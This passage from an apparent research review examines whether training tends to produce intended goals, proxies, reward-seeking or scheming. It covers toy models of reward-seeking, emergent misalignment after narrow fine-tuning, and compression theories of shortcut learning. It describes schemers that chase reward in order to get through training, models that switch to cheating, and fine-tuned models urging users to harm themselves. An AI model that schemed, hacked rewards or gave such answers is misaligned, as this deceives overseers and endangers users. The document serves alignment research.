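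Networks avoid memorizing, which shows that training favors some property, but not that schemers lack it. One obvious candidate is simplicity, which brings back the argument about simple goals. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about the biases of training would outweigh any counting argument. He also found the simplicity argument weak, mainly because scheming requires so much extra reasoning.

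Belrose and Pope are right that we can conclude very little from a count alone, as the four-bit example showed. But their addition example has the same limitation as the double descent experiments, because a proxy that fits all the test problems would also pass the test.

### Selecting motives by their behavior

The arguments so far assume that several kinds of model get the same reward. Real rewards are flawed, so some motives lead to more reward than others. Mallen and Shlegeris start from this difference in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) and suggest that a pattern of thought gains influence during training if it leads to behavior that training reinforces.

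Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that only wants to pass the correct tests loses reward whenever a test is wrong. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

- seeking reward itself, or something very closely tied to it
- scheming for a long-term goal that requires the model to get through training and into use
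- a mixture of narrow motives that together produce the right behavior in every training situation

Inductive bias then affects which of these a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a single motive that works everywhere may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones. Their comparison covers everything in the network that produces the behavior, whereas Hubinger compared only the goals.

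Whether narrow motives or a general one would be simpler could depend on how varied the training is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each kind of situation needs its own narrow motive, which takes 20 bits for what to pursue and 10 for when to pursue it. A general motive takes 20 bits for its target and 5,000 for the reasoning that turns it into good behavior in each situation. With 100 kinds of situation, the narrow motives take 3,000 bits in total, fewer than the general motive's 5,020, but with 1,000 kinds they take 30,000, and the general motive is much simpler. Similarly, in the grokking experiments, a general rule became more efficient than memorizing as the dataset grew.

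However, doing what the designers intend is also a general motive. If it takes about as much reasoning as reward-seeking, varied training favors the two equally over a mixture of narrow motives.

If a flawed reward is sometimes higher for disobeying instructions, training favors reward-seeking over the motive to follow instructions. Developers can improve the reward, or they can use *inoculation prompting*, which changes the instructions during training to ask for the behavior the reward encourages. A model that follows instructions then loses less reward.

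Pretraining may favor the intended motive by making it salient. A model has already learned from human text, and developers can give it documents that describe how it should behave, so the intended motive may be easy to elicit from the start. Mallen and Shlegeris note that pretraining still substantially influences how language models behave after reinforcement learning. Many models never discover some of the tricks that would earn them more reward, so training never reinforces those tricks.

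Other influences are harder to weigh. Narrow motives require little reasoning, so they are fast to compute. There are many more possible schemers than reward-seekers, but that may not affect which one training produces. A schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward might become an ordinary reward-seeker by losing its unused reasoning about long-term goals, since the network would be simpler without it.

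### How an early lead can grow

*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), by the research group Geodesic, uses a small mathematical model to show why the starting point could matter so much. In the model, training strengthens each option in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. If two motives earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the larger update and its lead grows.

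Suppose the intended motive drives 2% of attempts, a misaligned motive drives 1%, and both always succeed. The other 97% of attempts fail. Under Geodesic's equations, the ratio of the intended motive to the misaligned one grows from 2 to 1 at the start to about 50 to 1 by the time the success rate reaches 99%. If the starting shares were swapped, the misaligned motive would dominate by the same ratio, and the success rate would follow exactly the same curve.

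Longer training can move a model from the intended motive to a proxy that receives more reward, even if the model learned the intended motive first. In a second version, honest attempts at a task receive an average reward of 0.8 and cheating receives 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to make honest attempts, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Geodesic stresses that the equations don't prove that language models behave like this, although it cites a 2026 experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that found similar learning in language models set up to contain a mixture of such motives.

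### A toy model of reward-seeking

Geodesic's equations cover a single task. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a different toy model to ask whether training on more kinds of task makes reward-seeking more likely. Here a model counts as reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In one training environment, its expected reward is

R = pS + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability that it uses reward-seeking reasoning on a given attempt. S is its average reward when it does, which the post calls its reward-seeking skill. L is its average reward when it doesn't, called its *local skill* because the habits involved may work only in that environment.

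Each of these quantities is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on an underlying parameter through an S-shaped curve. Gradient descent pushes the three parameters with these strengths:

- toward more reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(S − L)
- toward better reward-seeking skill: pS(1 − S)
- toward better local skill: (1 − p)L(1 − L)

Suppose that p is 0.01, S is 0.8 and L is 0.2, so reward-seeking works much better but the model rarely tries it. The pushes are about 0.006 toward reward-seeking, 0.002 on skill at reward-seeking and 0.158 on local skill, which makes the push on local skill about 27 times as strong as the push toward reward-seeking. Local skill will probably catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, removing the reason to switch.

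The toy model also multiplies each push by a *learnability*, or how quickly that part improves. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough advantage or its skill improves fast enough.

Training in more environments can change whether a model learns reward-seeking or local skills. Suppose reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over completely to the others, while local skills don't carry over at all. With N environments, the push toward reward-seeking is then N times as strong as with one, while the push toward each local skill stays the same. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which training favors reward-seeking over local skills.

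We can estimate the critical diversity by holding S at 0.8, setting the learnabilities to 1 and finding how many environments are required for p to reach one half before L catches up with S. The number is about 26 if p starts at 1% and about 257 if p starts at 0.1%. While p is small, its growth is proportional to p², so a starting probability ten times lower requires about ten times as many environments. Doubling the learnability of local skills would double both numbers. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern, with critical diversity forming a nearly straight line against starting probability on log-log axes.

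The outcome depends heavily on what carries over between environments. If local skills carried over as well as reward-seeking, adding environments would strengthen the push toward each equally, and the number of environments, N, would cancel out of the estimate. In simulations with varied environments, reward-seeking did increase with diversity as long as it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skills.

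The equations don't include network size. A larger network might carry reward-seeking over to new environments more easily, but it might do the same for other skills. "Local skill" in the model also covers everything except reward-seeking, including a general motive to do what the designers intend. If that motive carries over just as well, the main reason to expect varied training to favor reward-seeking is much weaker.

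The post lists other assumptions that may be unrealistic: every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, both approaches can eventually reach perfect reward, the effects of different environments add up, and training uses all the environments at the same time. It also assumes that improving local skill, meaning ordinary skill at a task, doesn't improve reward-seeking skill. In practice, an AI that thinks about how its code will be graded still has to know how to write code. Allowing for this would make reward-seeking more likely to win in the toy model. But a commenter pointed out that the toy model also leaves out how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on local skill, it may be easier to keep improving local skill.

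The toy model is untested. The post proposes training language models in environments where reward-seeking gives a known advantage, then checking whether the equations predict how quickly it spreads. It also suggests testing whether adding environments lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting probability.

*Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that could use more than one pattern of reasoning. With reinforcement learning, the models came to use the pattern that worked best on each problem. When one type of problem made up most of the training data, the pattern suited to that type became more common overall. If reward-seeking behaves the same way, it might spread only in environments where it increases reward, instead of becoming a motive the model applies everywhere.

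Testing for reward-seeking is difficult because a reward-seeking model and one with the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, addresses this by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that pursuing the grader's approval and pursuing the intended goal require different behavior.

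## 2025–2026: fine-tuned language models and the preference for broad solutions

Researchers can test on a small scale whether training tends to produce a broad change in behavior rather than a narrow one. They fine-tune a finished language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior and see how far the behavior spreads.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. Betley's team used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Most answers were still harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and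 Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate of harmful answers as about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

### Forcing a model to stay narrow

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn a narrow rule (give bad advice on medical questions) or a broad one (give bad answers to everything). Both rules fit the training data because it contains only medical questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models learn the broad rule, which surveyed experts had failed to predict.

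"Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" (2025) describes fine-tuning models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on questions with subtly wrong answers, which GPT-4o wrote on subjects such as medicine and extreme sports. Every model tested became broadly misaligned while still writing coherent answers.

For a closer comparison, the researchers used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers first tried to confine the behavior to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Reducing that share to a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the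 time, so it had barely learned the narrow rule of giving bad advice only on medicine.

Adding a direct penalty to the loss worked better. The penalty grew as the model's predictions on other subjects moved away from those of the original model, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. The model could therefore represent the narrow rule, but it did not learn that rule through ordinary training.

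### Measuring efficiency and stability

To compare the two solutions, the team trained three matched pairs, each limited to a small addition at one middle layer of the model. The first pair added a single vector to the model's internal activity. The other two used low-rank adapters, one pair at rank 1 and the other at rank 32. A low-rank adapter consists of two thin matrices that adjust the layer while the original weights stay fixed.

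*Efficiency* here means how low the training loss gets for a given weight norm. The researchers scaled each learned addition to a range of norms and measured the loss at each one. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the broad solutions.

*Stability* means how little the training loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. The researchers replaced the learned addition x with

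x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets its strength. If ε is 0.6, for example, 80% of x remains. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions than for the broad ones. The narrow solutions also didn't last. When the team removed the KL penalty and continued training on bad medical advice, the models became broadly misaligned.

Varma and colleagues explained grokking using almost the same notion of efficiency. Their less efficient solution was memorization, whereas here it is another rule that also applies to new medical questions.

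The broad solution's lower loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the narrow solution was trained with an extra penalty, and we would not expect an added constraint to lower the training loss. The models' return to the broad solution is more convincing, because they started from the narrow one. In a 2025 talk on this work, Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize.

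### Why a broad change might be easier to learn

One explanation the team offers is that the broad rule needs no test for when to apply it. A narrowly misaligned model has to classify each question as medical or not, and any error or uncertainty raises its training loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broadly misaligned model gives each bad training answer a probability of 90%. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.105. A narrow model does equally well on 99 questions out of 100, but does not classify the last one as medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.1%. The loss on that question is 6.9, which raises the average to 0.173, about two thirds higher. The broad model would do badly on questions about cooking or history, but the training data contains none, so these errors do not raise its training loss.

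This is still a hypothesis. Language models are good at recognizing medical questions, so the test may add very little complexity. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why bad medical advice and praise for violence should belong to the same rule.

Pretraining may explain that. Soligo and colleagues did no pretraining experiments, but they found that the broad solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same norm did. A model trained on many texts about villains may already have a general concept of bad behavior, which fine-tuning can strengthen with a small change to the weights. This resembles the earlier argument that pointing to an existing concept takes few bits.

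*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested how pretraining data affects the spread of fine-tuned behavior, using a small model trained from scratch on artificial data. Each task had two valid answers, one of which the researchers arbitrarily labeled "misaligned". They varied how often that answer appeared in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to give it on one task in one domain. As the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Pretraining can therefore affect how far a narrow change spreads, although these artificial answers had no moral content that could link one kind of harm to another.

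### How broad the broad solution is

The broad rule applies more strongly to some prompts than to others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The form of the data also mattered. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the code versions produced less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%.

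Li and colleagues also dispute that misalignment has a single direction. Soligo's team had found that when models were fine-tuned on different datasets, their internal changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Li's team found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial versions of an Olmo model, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code versions. The rule "give bad answers to everything" may therefore be several partly separate rules, each broader than its training data.

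Better-chosen data can also make the learned rule narrower. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on poisonous recipes for fish and good recipes for everything else. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but gave some when a question involved fish or the sea. They had learned to misbehave only under a certain condition, though that condition covered more than recipes.

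*ContextLift* (2026) reports a similar problem and a possible remedy. Adding general safety data lowered misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but a single sentence hinting at the subject of the bad advice raised it again, to 58.2% in the medical case. With better-matched safety examples, the model stopped misbehaving in contexts that merely resembled its training data but still gave bad advice on more than 90% of new questions in the original domain. This weakens the claim that data mixing cannot produce a narrow solution.

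### Dataset artifacts and better-aligned solutions

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust the effect is. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the return to bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again during the second round of bad advice.

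Response length therefore explains much of why the repair seemed easy and permanent, but the initial misalignment was real, since Rao and colleagues reproduced it. The result is a reason to be cautious about claims of sudden changes during fine-tuning. It doesn't directly challenge the comparison of broad and narrow solutions, which they did not repeat.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that fit the bad data equally well without becoming so misaligned. They trained one Qwen model on one set of risky financial advice, using 29 schedules for changing the learning rate (the size of each training step), and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest gap in alignment was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale with 24 test questions but about 2 points with 320, so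 most of the apparent difference was noise. The researchers caution that all the schedules may have led to the same kind of solution.

Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, made much more difference. In 2026 a researcher posting as Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, compared four optimizers on four sizes of Qwen3 model. Misalignment rates varied sevenfold between optimizers and differed substantially even at the same training loss. Muon, which spreads the learned change over many directions in the weights, preserved alignment best. Adam and Lion, which concentrate the change in a few directions, did worse.

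When the team added a penalty that made Adam spread its changes more evenly, emergent misalignment from insecure code disappeared, with almost no increase in training loss. Plain SGD did not fit the pattern, so the explanation is incomplete. But the experiment shows that better-aligned solutions with similar loss exist, even though none of the 29 schedules produced one. The preference for the broad solution depends partly on the optimizer, as well as on the model and the data.

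### Model size and longer training

Larger models may be more prone to emergent misalignment, but the evidence conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code by having the models complete 240 unfinished sentences. The correlation between model size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for bad medical advice.

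The result for code comes mainly from the few models with about 200 billion parameters or more, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. The size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones tended to be less misaligned, although the trend was not statistically significant.

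Jason's team found no such trend. They tested 12 models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The models above 1 billion parameters all had roughly the same misalignment rate, but according to the post, this could be an artifact of the standard test.

Comparisons based on short questions may misrepresent the effect of model size. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer evaluation prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues add that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, for example by being deceptive or giving dangerous advice. We can't yet say whether size strengthens the preference for the broad solution.

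The evidence about longer training is better. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, models learned most of the task before they became measurably misaligned. One run of the largest model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. In the seven runs that became misaligned, training could have stopped with, on average, 93% of the task learned and no detectable misalignment.

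This resembles the most worrying case in the discussion of grokking, in which a model switches late in training from the intended rule to a more efficient proxy. However, a broad shift may have been present from the start but too weak for the test to detect. With medical data, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

### A general solution that nobody intended

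These experiments provide measurable evidence that training can lead language models to learn a more general rule rather than a narrower one. They also show that the general rule need not be the intended one. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a developer who wants a model to write convincing but wrong medical advice to test students. The developer intends the narrow rule, but the preference for broad solutions makes the model less likely to learn it.

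The same preference may help when the training data is good. Askin and colleagues took language models that had become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning and trained them on good answers from a single subject and task. Training on most of these small datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero across a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it. The researchers suggest that good behavior may spread so easily because the models had already received extensive safety training.

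Narrow fine-tuning can also have broad effects on reward models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed a reward model's preferences in seven others. The reversal was more complete than when the same data was used to train the reward model's base language model. A developer who used such a reward model would train other systems toward an unintended goal.

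## 2026: counting bits to predict when a learner drops the shortcut

The fine-tuning experiments show which rule a model learned, but not how much data it would have needed to learn a different one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (March 2026), Marty and colleagues proposed a theory that predicts that amount for classifiers. They treat learning as compression and assume that a network learns the rule that gives the shortest description of its training labels.

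### Paying for a rule and for its mistakes

Suppose one person wants to send another the labels of N training examples, and both already have the inputs. The sender can describe a rule, then add whatever information the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. The total length of this *two-part code* is

L + N × h

where L is the number of bits that describe the rule, and h is the average number of bits per label once the receiver has the rule. A label to which the rule gives probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. If a rule is wrong on 1% of labels and is 99% confident in every prediction, each correct label takes 0.0145 bits and each wrong one takes 6.64, which averages to about 0.081.

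The sender pays L only once, but the cost of the labels grows with the data. A short rule that makes some mistakes can therefore be cheaper for a small dataset, while a longer and more accurate rule is cheaper for a large one. The intended rule and the proxy cost the same when

L_intended + N × h_intended = L_proxy + N × h_proxy

Solving for N gives the amount of data at which the learner should switch:

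N* = (L_intended − L_proxy) / (h_proxy − h_intended)

This is the number of extra bits for the intended rule, divided by the number of bits it saves per label.

Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 4,800 more bits to describe than the proxy, and the proxy is wrong on 1% of labels. The intended rule saves 0.081 bits per label, so the learner switches to it after about 59,400 examples. If earlier training has taught the network most of what the intended rule requires, so that the gap is only 500 bits, the learner switches after about 6,200.

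| Labels the proxy gets wrong | Bits saved per label | Switch if the gap is 4,800 bits | Switch if the gap is 500 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 10,200 examples | 1,070 examples |
| 1% | 0.081 | 59,400 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 421,000 | 43,800 |
| None | 0 | never | never |

The number of exceptions needed varies much less than the number of examples. With a gap of 4,800 bits, the learner drops the proxy after about 1,020 exceptions if the proxy fails 10% of the time, and after about 420 if it fails 0.1% of the time. So adding exceptions helps a designer far more than adding the same number of ordinary examples.

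If the proxy never fails in training, the intended rule saves no bits in encoding the data, so no amount of data makes up for its extra length. Grokking has a similar crossover at a critical dataset size, but there the solutions are compared by squared weight norm instead of bits.

### Measuring a rule's cost by how fast a network learns it

To use the formula, we need a value for L. Marty and colleagues estimate it by *prequential coding*, in which the sender transmits the labels in order and encodes each block using a network trained on the labels already sent. The receiver can repeat the same training, so it gets the trained network without being sent the weights. The early labels take more bits to encode because the network hasn't learned the rule yet. The estimate of L is the total number of extra bits they take, compared with encoding each one at the final number of bits per label.

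For example, suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 labels, 0.5 for the next 1,000 and 0.1 after that. The estimate is 900 + 400 = 1,300 bits. If the network learned the same rule from half as many examples, the estimate would be 650.

The number of bits needed to learn a feature depends on the network, and can be very different from the length of a program that computes the feature. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) used a related measure on a small recurrent network that read sequences of ten numbers. The network learned two tests that can each be written in one line of code. Learning to detect whether a sequence contained a 1 took about 290 bits, while learning to detect whether the first and last numbers were equal took about 398,000.

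This difference may explain why the networks that Shah and colleagues trained in 2020 kept using the linear feature, even though a 7-slab rule would have given a shorter description of the labels if the rule's length were measured by its formula. If the rule's length measured by learning speed is more than about 4,000 bits, the networks behaved as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues did not measure that length, so the question is open.

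The estimate is also uncertain. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) call it a non-rigorous heuristic because the bits left after the subtraction are not a code that could be used to rebuild the network. In their tests on text and images, the estimate was well above the length of a valid code they developed.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the estimate. It proves that, for networks that fit their training data almost exactly, a nearly identical quantity is on average at least as large as the trained network's description length. The estimate may therefore be best read as an upper limit on that length. N* depends on the difference between two such estimates, and their errors might not cancel.

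### A test with digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits colored red or green. The network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or more. In one comparison, the large digits were red and the small ones green in 75% of the images, and the colors were reversed in the rest. The digit always determined the label, but color was a proxy that failed a quarter of the time, so encoding each label from color alone would take about 0.81 bits.

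The researchers estimated how many bits each rule takes by training networks on versions of the data in which only one feature was informative. They also considered half-learned rules, such as recognizing only a digit's rough shape, because these have a lower L and a higher h. From these estimates, they predicted the point at which a network would drop the shortcut.

They then trained new networks on datasets of many sizes, all containing both features. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images. Networks relied on color when trained on little data and on the digit when trained on more, and the switch happened close to the predicted dataset size.

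The researchers repeated this while varying how reliable the features were and how hard one of them was to learn. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay near the line where prediction and observation are equal, which rules out a large constant error. As the formula implies, networks abandoned color sooner when it was a worse predictor.

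This is a better test than a theory of this kind usually gets, because the predictions came from networks that learned each feature separately. But Marty and colleagues tested only one simple design, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating the bit counts requires training a new network for every dataset size. They also had to know the candidate rules in advance and build a dataset that isolated each one. It is hard to see how anyone would isolate a rule like "do what the designers want".

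The theory also assumes that the candidate rules share no features, so it predicts an abrupt switch. The networks switched gradually, presumably because they could combine some information from the digit with some from the color. The single unit in the four-bit example also learned a mixture of the intended rule and the proxy. With many partly useful features, there may be no single switching point to predict.

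### When more data favors a fragile rule

More data doesn't always help. In another comparison, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, so encoding the labels took about 0.61 bits each even with a perfect reading of the digit. They also made the two color schemes equally common, so color alone gave no information about the label.

However, each image now had a watermark, a strip of 32 black or white pixels along its right edge. The researchers drew it from 50 patterns for one color scheme and 50 different ones for the opposite scheme. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could tell which scheme applied, then read the label from the color. This would work even for the flipped labels but fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

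Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data. Adding patterns delayed the switch, while making the digit less reliable made it happen earlier.

The theory therefore gives two limits on the amount of data. Below the lower limit, the learner uses a simple proxy. Above the upper limit, it uses a complex rule that predicts the training labels better than the intended rule but fails in new situations. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can thus make a network more robust. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

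| Rule | Bits for the rule | Labels it gets wrong | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proxy | 200 | 10% | 0.469 |
| Intended rule | 5,000 | 2% | 0.141 |
| Complex, fragile rule | 20,000 | none | 0 |

The lower limit here is 4,800 / 0.328, or about 14,700 examples, and the upper limit is 15,000 / 0.141, or about 106,000. If the fragile rule took only 6,000 bits, the upper limit would fall to about 7,100, below the lower limit. The intended rule would then never need the fewest bits in total, and the learner would go straight from the proxy to the fragile rule at about 12,400 examples.

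Christiano's worry about human mistakes fits the same pattern. Suppose people answer 1% of the training questions wrong, in ways a model can predict, and a rule that predicts people's answers takes 4,800 more bits to describe than one that answers honestly. The honest rule then takes fewer bits in total, counting those needed to record people's mistakes, only up to about 59,400 questions. If the rule that predicts people takes fewer bits to describe, as Christiano feared, the honest rule never has the lower total.

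### What prior training changes

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a network adopt complex rules with less data, because the network has already learned part of what they require. Earlier experiments on language models support this. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using data in which a shortcut such as sentence length usually gave the right answer. The easier the intended feature was to extract from the pretrained model, relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions the model needed to see before it dropped the shortcut.

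Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The model had to continue a film review positively or negatively, depending on a feature of the prompt. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. The model responded correctly to prompts that contained only the shortcut once such prompts made up 5% of the training data. An easier task needed 1%, and a harder one needed 50%.

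Those results also show that a model can drop a shortcut without adopting the intended rule. In most of the tasks, extra examples that contradicted the shortcut did not reliably teach the model to respond to the intended feature when it appeared alone. The formula compares only the rules we give it, and a network may learn a rule that isn't among them.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how many bits of useful information fine-tuning adds to a model. The measure is used to distinguish drawing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and reports that when the ability is already there, a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of the model's best performance.

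A gap of 500 bits or less is therefore plausible for a concept that a model already has. But pretraining may also reduce the bits needed to describe the proxy and the fragile rule, in which case the upper limit on data could fall along with the lower one. Pham and colleagues found that larger image and language models relied less on shortcuts only when pretrained, which is consistent with a smaller gap, though they did not measure one.

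### From more data to larger networks

The crossover formula has no term for network size, and Marty and colleagues never varied it. To draw a conclusion about scale, we have to assume how size affects either the number of bits needed to describe each rule or how strongly training favors rules that need fewer bits.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss and found that the larger ones took fewer total bits to describe, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. They think this is partly because their method uses more computation on larger models. The result supports the idea that larger networks find simpler solutions, but it doesn't show how the difference in bits between two particular rules changes with model size.

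If a larger network halves the number of bits needed for each of the three rules in the table, both limits also halve, to about 7,300 and 53,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the larger network then learns the intended rule, while the smaller one learns the proxy. With 80,000, the larger network learns the fragile rule, while the smaller one learns the intended rule. If the larger network instead removes the same number of bits from each rule, neither limit changes.

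Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did vary size, in experiments on the move to a more complex rule. In one task, a small transformer saw a series of balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next. It could estimate the urn's contents from the draws, which works for any urn, or recognize which of its training urns it was seeing. With a moderate number of training urns, transformers first learned the general method and later moved to recognizing urns. Their theory puts this move at

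N* = [(K_m^β − K_g^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1 − α))

where N* is the number of training steps, K_m and K_g are the complexities of the memorizing and general methods, and ΔL is the difference in their average loss. The remaining numbers, which the researchers fitted to the networks' behavior, describe how heavily training penalizes complexity (β) and how quickly evidence accumulates (α and γ). If β is 1 and α is 0, this has the same form as the crossover formula. The theory predicted the networks' outputs closely across three kinds of task.

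Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. Even lowering β from 1 to 0.9 reduces the difference in complexity between the intended and fragile rules in the table from 15,000 to about 5,300. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less, whereas the hopeful argument about scale relies on them penalizing it more.

A weaker penalty on complexity would also help a network drop a simple proxy sooner. So whether larger networks reduce the complexity of every rule by the same proportion or just penalize complexity less, these theories predict that they will behave somewhat like smaller networks with more data. Larger size would then favor the intended rule only between the two limits.

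It doesn't help when the proxy never fails in training. Size can then favor the intended rule only by making it take fewer bits to describe than the proxy. Prior training can sometimes do this. For the feature that was easiest to extract, Cruz and colleagues' GPT-2 models learned the intended rule even when the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. None of these studies tested whether making a network larger can do the same.
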